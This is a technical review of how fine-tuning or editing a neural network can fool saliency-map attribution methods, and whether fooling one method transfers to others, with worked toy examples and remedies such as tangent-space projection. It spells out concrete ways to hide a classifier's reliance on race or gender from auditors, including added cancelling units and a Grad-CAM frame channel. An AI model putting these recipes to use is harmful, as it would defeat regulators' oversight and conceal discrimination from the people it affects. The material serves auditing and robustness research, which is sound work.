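# Whether fooling one saliency method fools the others: gradient and modified-backpropagation attributions under model manipulation

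## The attribution methods and what it means to fool them

An attribution method scores each feature of a neural network's input by its contribution to one prediction. For an image, the features are pixels and the scores form a saliency map, a heatmap whose bright regions should mark the evidence behind the prediction. Engineers use saliency maps to debug classifiers, for instance to check whether a network that recognises boats relies on the boat or on the water around it. Some attribution methods compute the map from the network's derivatives, while others send a signal backwards through the network by special rules. Different methods can produce quite different maps for the same image.

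An outside auditor might also want such a map. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, describe a case in which the map would mislead the auditor. A company wants to deploy a network that predicts people's income. The regulator can check its accuracy on held-out data, but checking whether it uses race as evidence is harder, and an attribution method is the natural tool. The developer knows that the network is biased and, rather than fix it, retrains it slightly so that the map hides the bias. The regulator has neither the original network nor the training data, so it has no older map for comparison. Heo and colleagues simulated this on a public dataset of adult incomes. Race and sex had high scores in the map of their first classifier but not in the map of the retrained one, which had essentially the same accuracy.

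A careful auditor would run a second attribution method, which would have exposed the network if the retraining had cleaned up only one method's map, but not if the other maps had changed with it. Heo and colleagues found cases of both. Most experiments on this question date from 2018 to 2023 and use convolutional networks, image classifiers whose lower layers slide small learned filters across the picture.

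### Manipulating the network

Model manipulation means changing a network's weights or structure so that its maps change while its predictions stay nearly the same. Heo and colleagues do it by fine-tuning, that is, by training a finished network a little further. Their training objective has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_C(w) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_F(w, w_0)$$

Here $w$ is the weights, $w_0$ is the original weights, and $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the ordinary classification loss, which keeps the predictions accurate. The penalty $\mathcal{L}_F$ shrinks as the saliency map approaches what the manipulator wants, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two terms. This objective is enough because a saliency map is itself a function of the weights, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to change it.

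A better-known attack leaves the network alone and changes the image. In the same year Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, added a barely visible perturbation $\delta x$ to a picture so that the network's output stayed about the same while the map came to resemble a target of their choice. With $g$ for the network's output, $h$ for the map and $h^t$ for the target, they minimised

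$$\lVert h(x+\delta x) - h^t \rVert^2 + \gamma \lVert g(x+\delta x) - g(x) \rVert^2$$

over the image, using a few thousand steps of gradient descent for each picture. The result is one doctored picture. A manipulated network, by contrast, misleads on pictures that the manipulator never saw, and Heo and colleagues measured their success on validation images that had played no part in the fine-tuning. An auditor who brings fresh photographs has escaped the doctored picture and is still exposed to the doctored network. Findings about perturbed inputs do not automatically hold for changed weights, and only changed weights are at issue from here on.

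Fine-tuning fools a saliency method only if the new map misrepresents what the network relies on. If fine-tuning had made the network rely on new pixels, the new map would be correct. Heo and colleagues tested this by destroying parts of each image in the order of a map's scores and recording how fast the prediction deteriorated, which should happen quickly if the map is good. They ran the test on 10,000 images with DenseNet121, a standard image classifier. When they used the original map's order, the curves for the original and manipulated networks were almost identical, so both networks still seemed to depend on the same regions. Using the new map's order damaged the prediction less than using a random order. This is decent evidence that the new map was wrong, although they plot the curves for only one combination of network, attribution method and manipulation.

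Manipulators can have two rather different aims. Uninformative-map manipulation, which Heo and colleagues call passive fooling, moves the map away from the evidence whatever the class. They tried three versions:

- Location fooling penalises the squared distance between the map and a fixed mask, such as a frame one-seventh of the image wide, so that the border lights up on every picture.
- Top-k fooling penalises any score that remains on the pixels that ranked in the top k per cent of the original map.
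- Centre-mass fooling rewards distance between the map's new centre of mass and its old one.

Class-specific manipulation changes the maps of chosen classes. Heo and colleagues swap two of them and call this active fooling. With $h_c(w)$ for the map of class $c$ under weights $w$, the penalty for each image is proportional to

$$\lVert h_{c_1}(w) - h_{c_2}(w_0)\rVert^2 + \lVert h_{c_2}(w) - h_{c_1}(w_0)\rVert^2$$

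so the new map for class $c_1$ should match the old map for $c_2$, and the reverse. Their classes were African elephant and firetruck. They pasted photographs of both into a two-by-two block, varying the positions so that the network could not simply memorise where to light up, and computed the penalty on these composites while computing the classification loss on ordinary ImageNet pictures. They regard this split as the key to keeping the accuracy.

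Either kind of penalty contains the map of one attribution method, the target method. Transfer is a change in the map of another method, one not included in the objective. Transfer has a direction, so manipulating a network against method P and then examining method Q can give a different result from manipulating it against Q and examining P. A second method is useful to the auditor to the extent that transfer *to* it is weak.

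### Methods that use the true gradient

The methods are easiest to compare on a network small enough to work out by hand. The one below comes from none of the papers. It has two inputs, two hidden units and two classes, and the input is x = (2, 1):

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) = 1
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2) = 3
- score of class A = 2h1 + h2 = 5
- score of class B = −h1 + h2 = 2

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, returns its argument if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit is "on" when its argument is positive. Both units are on here, and the network predicts class A.

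The oldest method on the list is the plain gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied to large image classifiers. Writing $S_c(x)$ for the score of class $c$, the map is

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

or how much the score would move if each pixel changed by a tiny amount. (Simonyan and colleagues display the absolute value, and for colour images the largest value across the colour channels.) In the example, the chain rule adds up two routes. For class A the route through h1 contributes 2 × (1, −1) = (2, −2) and the route through h2 contributes 1 × (1, 1), for a total of (3, −1). For class B the routes contribute (−1, 1) and (1, 1), which sum to (0, 2): a small increase in x1 raises h1 and h2 equally, and their effects on B cancel.

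Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature, $x \odot \partial S_c / \partial x$, where $\odot$ means element by element. Shrikumar and colleagues, in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), explain the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. In the example, the attributions are (6, −1) for A and (0, 2) for B, which sum to the class scores, 5 and 2. The estimate can be wrong for a single feature. Setting x1 to zero lowers A from 5 to 1, a loss of 4 rather than the estimated 6, because h1 switches off before x1 reaches zero.

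That kind of error is worst where the function goes flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the one-variable network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Between x = 0 and x = 2 its output rises from 0 to 1, yet at x = 2 the slope is zero, and so is any score based on the slope at that point. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$, for images usually all black, to the actual input:

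$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

For the flat function this gives 2 × ½ = 1, the full rise. The method satisfies completeness, which means that the scores always sum to the change in output from the baseline to the input. It also satisfies implementation invariance, which means that two networks with the same output for every input get the same map, even if their internal structure differs. Any method that uses only the derivatives of the output with respect to the input has this property. In the two-class example, with (0, 0) as the baseline, both units are on along the entire line, so the gradient is constant and Integrated Gradients equals gradient times input.

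SmoothGrad averages in another way. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, noticed that the gradient of an image classifier can fluctuate sharply between pictures that look identical, and proposed to average the maps of $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

They found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range looked best and that averaging more than about 50 copies made little further difference. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 switches h1 off in about 8 per cent of the copies. In those copies the gradient is (1, 1) for both classes, and the averages over all copies are roughly (2.84, −0.84) for A and (0.08, 1.92) for B.

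Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the last convolutional layer, where each filter $k$ produces a feature map $F^k$, a small grid that records where in the picture the filter responded. They average the gradient of the class score over that grid to get one weight per filter, then add up the feature maps with those weights and keep the positive part:

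$$a_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial F^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k a_k^c F^k\Big)$$

$Z$ is the number of cells in the grid, which is only 14 by 14 for the VGG networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. The gradient in this formula passes only through the higher layers, those nearest the output, which turn features into class scores. The toy network has no grid, so Grad-CAM has nothing to locate in it.

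Gradient times activation is gradient times input computed at an inner layer. Grad-CAM differs from it by averaging the gradient over the grid. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) point out that in networks such as ResNet, which average their last feature maps before the final layer, the gradient at those maps is already the same in every cell, so Grad-CAM's averaging changes nothing. At earlier layers the gradient does vary between cells, and they argue that averaging it there removes what the map could show about the class.

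### Methods that change the backward pass

Backpropagation computes the gradient by passing a signal from the class score back to the input, layer by layer, multiplying by the weights. At a ReLU, it lets the signal through if the unit was on and stops it otherwise. Modified-backpropagation methods replace some of these steps with different rules, so the values they produce at the input are no longer derivatives of the network.

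DeconvNet is the earliest of them. Zeiler and Fergus introduced it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to reveal which patterns in the input excite a given feature map. Simonyan and colleagues compared it with the gradient layer by layer and found that the two treat convolutions and pooling alike and differ only at the ReLU. Guided Backprop, by Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combines both treatments. If $z$ is the argument of the ReLU in the forward pass and $r$ the signal that arrives from above, the three rules are:

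| Method | The signal passes the ReLU if |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | z > 0 |
| DeconvNet | r > 0 |
| Guided Backprop | z > 0 and r > 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues wanted to block the negative signals, which belong to units that lower the score, and got much sharper pictures. They state that the result is an "imputed version" of the gradient, not the true gradient.

In the example, backpropagating class A's score gives signals of 2 at h1 and 1 at h2. Both signals are positive and both units are on, so Guided Backprop returns the ordinary gradient, (3, −1). The −1 remains because the rule applies only at ReLUs, not at the input. For class B, the signals are −1 at h1 and 1 at h2. Guided Backprop sets the −1 to zero, leaving only the path through h2, so it returns (1, 1) instead of the true gradient, (0, 2).

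DeconvNet agrees with Guided Backprop on this input because both units are on. At x = (1, 2) the unit h1 would be off. The gradient and Guided Backprop for class A would then both be (1, 1), but DeconvNet would still produce (3, −1) because it ignores whether h1 is on. Sundararajan and colleagues say DeconvNet passes a signal only through units that are on, which does not match the rule given by Simonyan and colleagues and by Springenberg and colleagues.

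Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, or LRP, is a family of rules that Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced. It starts with the class score itself, calls it relevance, and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides their shares among the next layer down, until it reaches the pixels. The guiding idea is conservation: each layer should hold the same total. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, set out the most basic version, the epsilon rule. Let $z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$ be the contribution of unit $j$, with activation $a_j$, to unit $k$ in the layer above. Then, with a sign term that keeps the denominator away from zero,

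$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}\big)}\,R_k$$

Each unit receives relevance in proportion to its contribution, including negative contributions. With a negligible ε, the 5 points of class A split into 2 for h1 and 3 for h2. The inputs contributed 2 and −1 to h1, for a sum of 1, so the 2 points at h1 become 4 for x1 and −2 for x2. The inputs contributed 2 and 1 to h2, so its 3 points become 2 for x1 and 1 for x2. The totals for class A are therefore (6, −1). The same calculation gives (0, 2) for class B. Both maps equal gradient times input, and there is a general mathematical reason for this agreement.

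A larger ε absorbs more relevance, especially where contributions are weak or cancel out. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* sets ε to 1 in the final, fully connected layer. If both layers of the example used that value, the map for A would shrink to about (2.92, −0.21), and 2.29 of the 5 points would be lost.

The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately. In its usual form it reads

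$$R_j = \sum_k \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}^+} - \beta\,\frac{z_{jk}^-}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}^-}\right)R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,\ \beta \ge 0$$

where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the positive and negative parts of a contribution. The choice of α and β decides how much weight counter-evidence gets. With α = 2 and β = 1, the 2 points at h1 would again become 4 for x1 and −2 for x2. With α = 1 and β = 0, x1 would take both points and x2 nothing.

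Setting β to zero produces the z-plus rule, provided the activations are not negative, as after a ReLU. Dombrowski and colleagues write it with the positive weights $w^+$ alone:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}^+}\,R_k$$

Negative weights drop out of the calculation. For class A, the weights into the output are 2 and 1, both positive, so the split is 2 and 3 as before. At h1, the only positive weight leads to x1, which receives both points. At h2, the 3 points divide into 2 and 1. The map is (4, 1). In the first layer, Dombrowski and colleagues use a variant that accounts for the lowest and highest values a pixel can take. They also start from a relevance of 1 instead of the class score, which only rescales the map.

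Class B has a negative weight from h1, so both points go to h2. They then split 2 to 1, which gives the map (1.33, 0.67).

In practice people mix the rules. In all their experiments, Heo and colleagues apply the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers near the output and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers below. They compute many of their LRP maps at the last convolutional layer, or at the last block of layers in newer networks, instead of propagating relevance down to the pixels, so these maps have a scale close to Grad-CAM's.

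A small composite for the example would use the epsilon rule, with negligible ε, for the output layer and the α = 1, β = 0 rule for the hidden layer. Class A keeps its z-plus map, (4, 1). For class B, the epsilon rule gives h1 a relevance of −1 and h2 a relevance of 3. All of h1's −1 goes to x1, while h2's 3 is split into 2 for x1 and 1 for x2, so the map is (1, 1).

### One input, two classes

A method is class-sensitive if explaining a different class changes its map. For the example, this is measured by the cosine of the angle between the two maps, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and differ only in size, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

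| Method | Map for class A | Map for class B | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (3, −1) | (0, 2) | −0.32 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | (2.84, −0.84) | (0.08, 1.92) | −0.24 |
| Gradient times input; Integrated Gradients; LRP epsilon, negligible ε | (6, −1) | (0, 2) | −0.16 |
| Guided Backprop; DeconvNet | (3, −1) | (1, 1) | 0.45 |
| LRP composite | (4, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.86 |
| LRP z-plus | (4, 1) | (1.33, 0.67) | 0.98 |

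Every row uses the same network and input, but some rules separate the classes much less than others. Under the z-plus rule, the maps for the two classes are nearly proportional, so a viewer who saw them as heatmaps, each scaled to its own maximum, would have trouble telling them apart.

An example with two inputs and eight weights can't show how a classifier with millions of weights behaves, but people who look at real maps report something similar. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Guided Backprop produced nearly identical maps for the cat and the dog in one photograph, while Grad-CAM highlighted whichever animal was being explained. Smilkov and colleagues used pictures with two objects and subtracted the map for one class from the map for the other. SmoothGrad separated the classes best and Guided Backprop worst, and they left the reason as an open question. Both groups judged the maps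 by eye and were promoting their own methods. The plain gradient may also be less sensitive to the class than it appears in the table. Rebuffi and colleagues cite earlier work in which its maps, like those of DeconvNet and Guided Backprop, tended to be insensitive to the class.

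## What theory predicts about transfer

Some pairs of attribution methods have formulas that compute the same map, so any manipulation changes both maps in the same way. Other pairs depend on different parts of the network, so a manipulator can change one map without changing the other. For many pairs, the definitions are enough to tell which case applies, without training a network.

### LRP and gradient times input

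In the two-class example, LRP with the epsilon rule gave the same maps as gradient times input. This happens in every ReLU network without biases, as long as ε is negligible and the epsilon rule applies in every layer. Let $z_k=\sum_j a_j w_{jk}$ be the argument of unit $k$ and $a_k$ its activation. The claim is that the relevance of every unit equals its activation times the gradient at that unit:

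$$R_k = a_k\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_k}$$

At the output this is true by definition, since LRP starts with the class score and the derivative of the score with respect to itself is 1. If it is true for one layer, the epsilon rule gives, for the layer below,

$$R_j=\sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\,R_k = a_j\sum_k w_{jk}\,\frac{a_k}{z_k}\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_k}$$

For a ReLU, the ratio $a_k/z_k$ equals the derivative, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The sum is therefore the chain rule for $\partial S_c/\partial a_j$, and the claim also holds for the layer below. At the pixels, this gives $R_i = x_i\,\partial S_c/\partial x_i$, which is gradient times input.

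*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) proves a more general version. For any activation function $f$, the epsilon rule is equivalent to backpropagating with the ratio $f(z)/z$ in place of the derivative $f'(z)$, then multiplying by the input. With a sigmoid, $f(0)$ is not zero, so the ratio can become very large near $z=0$. Ancona and colleagues found that the resulting maps concentrated on a few features and meant little. The rule's equivalence to gradient times input therefore depends on the ReLU.

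The literature disagrees on whether the equality survives biases. The proof by Ancona and colleagues allows them, but Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the equality then fails. The answer depends on whether the denominator includes the bias. Suppose the first hidden unit of the example were h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2 + 1), which is 2 at x = (2, 1) and receives 4 points of relevance for class A. Ancona and colleagues include the bias, which makes the denominator 2, so the inputs get 4 and −2, as in gradient times input, and the bias gets the remaining 2 points. If the denominator contains only the inputs' contributions, it is 1, and the inputs get 8 and −4.

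Where the identity holds, a manipulation aimed at gradient times input changes LRP by exactly the same amount, so an auditor learns nothing more by running both methods. The identity does not hold for LRP's z-plus, alpha-beta and composite rules.

### Grad-CAM and the averaged gradient

The same argument can stop at an inner layer. At a convolutional layer, let $F^k_i$ be the activation of channel $k$ in cell $i$ of the grid and $g^k_i = \partial S_c/\partial F^k_i$ the gradient there. If only the epsilon rule acts above this layer, the relevance in a cell, summed over channels, is the activation times the gradient. Grad-CAM, before its final ReLU, replaces each gradient by its average over the $Z$ cells:

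$$M_i=\sum_k F^k_i\, g^k_i, \qquad L_i=\sum_k F^k_i\,\bar g^k, \qquad \bar g^k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i'} g^k_{i'}$$

Heo, Joo and Moon use the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and compute many of their LRP maps at the last convolutional layer. If only epsilon-rule layers lie above that layer, such a map is activation times gradient, which is closely related to Grad-CAM. (This is an inference from their set-up, and biases or a large ε would make the match less exact.) Transfer between these LRP maps and Grad-CAM would then reveal little about pixel-level LRP maps.

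In networks such as ResNet, the averaging changes nothing because the gradient in every cell is the channel's weight in the final linear layer divided by $Z$. $M$ and $L$ therefore differ only by Grad-CAM's final ReLU, so a manipulation that alters only negative values does not change the Grad-CAM map.

In VGG networks, fully connected layers treat each cell differently, so either map can change while the other stays the same. Suppose a grid has two cells and one channel, which is equally active in both cells, F = (1, 1). With a weight of 3 on the left cell and −1 on the right, the score is 2, activation times gradient is (3, −1) and Grad-CAM is (1, 1). Swapping the weights changes activation times gradient to (−1, 3) but doesn't change the score or Grad-CAM.

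For the opposite case, suppose one channel has activation 1 in the left cell and 0 in the right, and a second channel has 0 in the left and 1 in the right. The first channel's weight is 3 on the left, the second's is 1 on the right, and both weights on the inactive cells are 0. The score is 4, activation times gradient is (3, 1), and Grad-CAM is (1.5, 0.5). If the weight on the inactive cell changes to −3 for the first channel and 5 for the second, the score and activation times gradient stay the same, because inactive cells contribute nothing to either. Grad-CAM, however, becomes (0, 3). It averages each channel's gradients over all cells, including those where the activation is zero, and a manipulator can set the gradients there freely as long as real images never activate those cells.

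Sarpong and Commey describe HiResCAM, a later variant that drops the averaging to make its attributions more faithful, though somewhat less smooth. The second edit would not affect HiResCAM, but the first could.

### Edits that leave the function unchanged

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed that attribution methods should satisfy implementation invariance, which means that networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. The plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad satisfy it, so an edit that never changes the output cannot change their attributions. Such an edit can change the attributions of Grad-CAM, Guided Backprop and most LRP rules, because they also use hidden activations or weights.

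Not every such edit moves them. If a developer multiplies the weights into a hidden unit by 10 and divides the weights out of it by 10, the output is the same, and so are all the maps. But consider adding two identical hidden units to the two-class example, h3 = h4 = ReLU(x2), with weights of 4 and −4 into class A. They cancel for every input. At x = (2, 1) the maps for class A change as follows:

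| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient; SmoothGrad | unchanged | unchanged |
| Gradient times input; Integrated Gradients; LRP epsilon | (6, −1) | (6, −1) |
| Guided Backprop; DeconvNet | (3, −1) | (3, 3) |
| LRP z-plus | (4, 1) | (2.22, 2.78) |

Guided Backprop blocks the negative signal at h4 and lets the positive one through at h3. The z-plus rule ignores the negative weight and gives h3 four-ninths of the relevance. Both maps now attribute much more to x2 than before, although the classifier still computes the same function.

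This edit does not change the map from the previous section's LRP composite, because the epsilon rule on top passes the two cancelling amounts down to the same input. A longer edit uses the expression (x1 − x2) − x1 + x2, which is zero for every input and can be computed by six ReLU units, two for each term. Adding it to class A with a weight of 2 changes the composite map from (4, 1) to (2, 3). Sarpong and Commey list LRP as implementation-invariant for "standard rules". This is correct for the epsilon rule in a ReLU network, where LRP equals gradient times input, but the example contradicts it for z-plus.

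Grad-CAM needs a different trick, since two identical channels with opposite weights would cancel in its map as well. Suppose that the network averages its last feature maps before a linear layer, and that the developer has one spare channel in each of the last two convolutional layers:

1. In the lower layer, set the channel's weights to zero and its bias to 1, so that it equals 1 everywhere on every image.
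2. In the upper layer, give the spare channel a 3-by-3 filter that subtracts the nine neighbouring values from a bias of 9. Inside the grid the result is 0. At the edges, where the filter overlaps the zero padding, it is 3, and in the corners 5.
3. Connect this channel to the class score with a large positive weight, and subtract the resulting constant from the score's bias.

Adding a channel that receives no input from the pixels can put a bright frame on every Grad-CAM map without changing the function the network computes. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad therefore stay exactly the same. Some of the networks with an added branch, discussed later, use this kind of manipulation.

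### Free directions off the data manifold

Fine-tuning preserves the model's predictions on realistic inputs but not on all inputs, which leaves a manipulator room to change the gradient itself. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, show how much room there is. They assume, as is common in machine learning, that real data lie on a thin, possibly curved surface in the space of all inputs, called the data manifold. Most combinations of pixel values look like static and are far from any photograph.

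Their introductory example is a bank that scores loan applicants by gender (1 or −1) and income, with weights 0.9 and 0.1. The plain gradient equals the weights and exposes the discrimination. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes, which is 0.4 times income for every applicant. Since 0.4 × income − taxes is always zero, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The gradient over gender, income and taxes changes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000), which makes gender look negligible. The new gradient correctly describes the new function, whose score would change sharply if someone's taxes were not 0.4 times their income. But no applicant fits that description, and the bank's decisions still depend mainly on gender.

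The general theorem concerns a manifold $S$ of dimension $d$ in a space of $D$ inputs, with $d$ much smaller than $D$. For any classifier $g$ with bounded derivatives and any target map $h^t$, there is another classifier $\tilde g$ that agrees with $g$ everywhere on $S$ and whose map satisfies

$$\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(h_{\tilde g,i}(x)-h^t_i(x)\big)^2\le\frac dD\qquad\text{for all }x\in S$$

The proof splits the local coordinates of an input into two groups: $u$, with $d$ components, runs along the manifold, while $n$, with $D-d$ components, leads away from it and is zero on it. Near a point of $S$, define

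$$\tilde g(u,n)=g(u,0)+\sum_{m} n_m\,v_m(u)$$

The added terms vanish on the manifold, so the output there is unchanged. But the derivative with respect to $n_m$ becomes $v_m(u)$, which the manipulator can choose to match the target. The proof covers the whole manifold by blending these local definitions with smooth weights that sum to one. Only the $d$ derivatives along the manifold cannot be changed. When all maps are rescaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, each of these derivatives contributes a squared error of at most 1, which gives the bound $d/D$.

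Anders and colleagues prove the theorem for the plain gradient, for gradient times input (by dividing the target by the input), and for LRP with the epsilon rule (by using its identity with gradient times input). They treat Integrated Gradients only for flat data and logistic regression. The theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists, but gradient descent on a particular network may not find it.

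The plain gradient, gradient times input and epsilon-rule LRP all use the same gradient, so a manipulator who chooses the gradient also determines the other two attributions. Both equal the new gradient multiplied by the image, so they change little where pixel values are near zero.

A manipulation that changes the gradient can leave other methods unaffected. In the bank example, a manipulator can replace the added term with a hidden unit, ReLU(1 + 0.4 × income − taxes), which equals 1 for every applicant. If the manipulator connects this unit to the score with a weight of −1,000 and adds 1,000 to the bias, the decisions stay the same but the gradient becomes (0.9, −399.9, 1000). Guided Backprop blocks the negative signal at the hidden unit and still returns (0.9, 0.1, 0). The z-plus rule also drops the negative weight. The cancelling pair of units above has the opposite effect, so a manipulator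 can change either the gradient or Guided Backprop while leaving the other unchanged.

Grad-CAM can also stay the same when a manipulation changes the gradient at the pixels. This happens if an edit to the lower layers changes how the network responds to unrealistic pixels but preserves its feature maps on real images, because the higher layers then receive the same input as before.

### How the theorem fares in experiments

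Anders and colleagues tested the idea on networks by fine-tuning image classifiers with an objective much like that of Heo and colleagues. One term penalised differences between the outputs of the old and new networks on the training images, and the other penalised differences between the new network's map and a target in the shape of the number 42. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), and VGG16 for CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). The table gives the test accuracy in per cent and, in brackets, the mean squared difference between the old and new class probabilities.

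| Target method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 98.97 | 94.72 | 92.47 |
| Plain gradient | 98.84 (0.0012) | 94.58 (0.0001) | 91.77 (0.0084) |
| Gradient times input | 98.96 (0.0011) | 94.48 (0.0002) | 91.53 (0.0093) |
| Integrated Gradients | 98.95 (0.0013) | 94.65 (0.0001) | 91.62 (0.0071) |
| LRP | 98.95 (0.0012) | 94.68 (0.00004) | 92.08 (0.0065) |

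The new maps closely resembled the 42, with a structural similarity of around 0.8 (1 means identical). Anders and colleagues put the change in accuracy at about 0.2 per cent, which fits the two simpler datasets. On CIFAR10, accuracy fell by between 0.4 and 0.9 percentage points. That is still small, but the networks' outputs on the data no longer match as exactly as the theorem requires.

The theorem doesn't apply to the LRP row, because the experiments used the z-plus rule and the proof covers only the epsilon rule. The row shows that a direct attack on z-plus LRP works, but not whether an attack on the gradient would also change the z-plus LRP attributions.

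Two papers offer some direct evidence on transfer. Anders and colleagues write that a single network produced the manipulated gradient, gradient-times-input and Integrated Gradients maps in their example pictures, and conclude that the manipulation generalises across these methods. This is hard to reconcile with their tables, which list a separate network for each method, and they support the conclusion with pictures rather than a transfer rate. *You Shouldn't Trust Me* (2020) reports fooling six methods at once, including Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, by penalising the gradient for one feature.

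### Projection as a remedy

If a manipulator can change the gradient only in directions that lead off the manifold, an auditor can remove those components. Anders and colleagues propose projecting the map $h(x)$ onto the tangent space, the flat space of directions along the manifold at the input $x$. The new map is $\hat h(x)=P\,h(x)$, where $P$ is the projection. Two classifiers that agree on the manifold have the same derivatives along it, so their projected gradients are identical. In the bank example, the original and manipulated gradients both project to about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), and gender again ranks highest.

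For images, nobody knows the manifold, so $P$ has to be estimated from data. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a 30-dimensional plane through each image's nearest neighbours in the training set. On CIFAR10, the nearest neighbours looked quite different from the image, so they instead trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, for each class. They then took the directions in which its reconstructions vary most. This took about 48 hours on four GPUs.

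The projected maps of the original and manipulated networks looked much alike, which supports both the remedy and the explanation that the manipulation had mostly used off-manifold directions. Anders and colleagues then tested what an adversary who knew about the projection could do, by training networks to manipulate the projected maps directly. The projected maps were considerably harder to manipulate than ordinary maps, even when the penalty on the map had more than twice its usual weight.

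In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) found that maps closer to the tangent space were also easier for people to make sense of, on datasets from handwritten digits to chest X-rays.

The remedy depends on an accurate estimate of $P$, which Anders and colleagues call computationally demanding and challenging for ImageNet. The estimate also requires a lot of suitable data, which the regulator in the income example might not have without the training set. The remedy does not help against the frame in Grad-CAM, which involves no change to the function.

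### What completeness and averaging restrict

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores in Integrated Gradients, but this gives little protection against manipulation because it is only one equation for all the scores, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. In the bank example, suppose an applicant has gender 1, income 0.5 and taxes 0.2, and the baseline is all zeros. The scores are (0.9, 0.05, 0) before the manipulation and (0.9, 200.05, −200) after it, and both sets add up to 0.95.

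Many ways of displaying a map discard even this constraint. Anders and colleagues, for example, take absolute values and rescale each map to a total of 1, which hides the sum that completeness fixes. The manipulator can also change the sum itself by changing the model's output at an all-black baseline. A test of accuracy on photographs would miss this change because it will not include an all-black picture.

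The path from the baseline to the input is a better safeguard. The theorem's construction needs the right value and slope only on the manifold, and the manipulator can choose how far the edit extends beyond it. If the edit extends only a short distance, the plain gradient is wrong on every real image, but Integrated Gradients hardly changes because most of the path lies outside the edited region. If the edit extends far, as in the bank example, Integrated Gradients changes with the gradient. This is more likely than it might seem with a black baseline, because the path then consists of darkened copies of the photograph, which may themselves lie close to the manifold.

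Transfer also depends on how curved the network is along the path. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, epsilon-rule LRP and Integrated Gradients coincide on a linear model, and they found that a shallow classifier of film reviews behaved almost like one. In such a network, manipulating one of these methods manipulates all three. Transfer in the reverse direction, from Integrated Gradients to the plain gradient, is not guaranteed, because the image is a single point on the path and the gradient there has no weight in the integral.

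SmoothGrad replaces the path by a cloud of noisy copies. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, show that, with enough copies, it equals the plain gradient of a different function, the network's output blurred with Gaussian noise. Sarpong and Commey add that this is true only if the average keeps the signs of the gradients. Wang and colleagues use the result to bound how much the map can change when the image does, but it also limits changes in the weights. Suppose that the old and new outputs differ by at most η on every input, noisy ones included. The two SmoothGrad maps, treated as vectors, can then differ by at most

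$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\approx 0.8\,\frac{\eta}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. (The bound is derived here by writing the gradient of the blurred function as $\mathbb{E}[f(x+\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon]/\sigma^2$.) The plain gradient has no such bound. Add the ripple 0.01 × sin(1000x) to a function of one variable, and its output changes by at most 0.01 while its slope changes by up to 10. Integrated Gradients changes by at most 0.02. With σ = 0.15 the effect on SmoothGrad is practically zero in the limit of many copies, although an average over 50 copies would still leave a random error of about 1.

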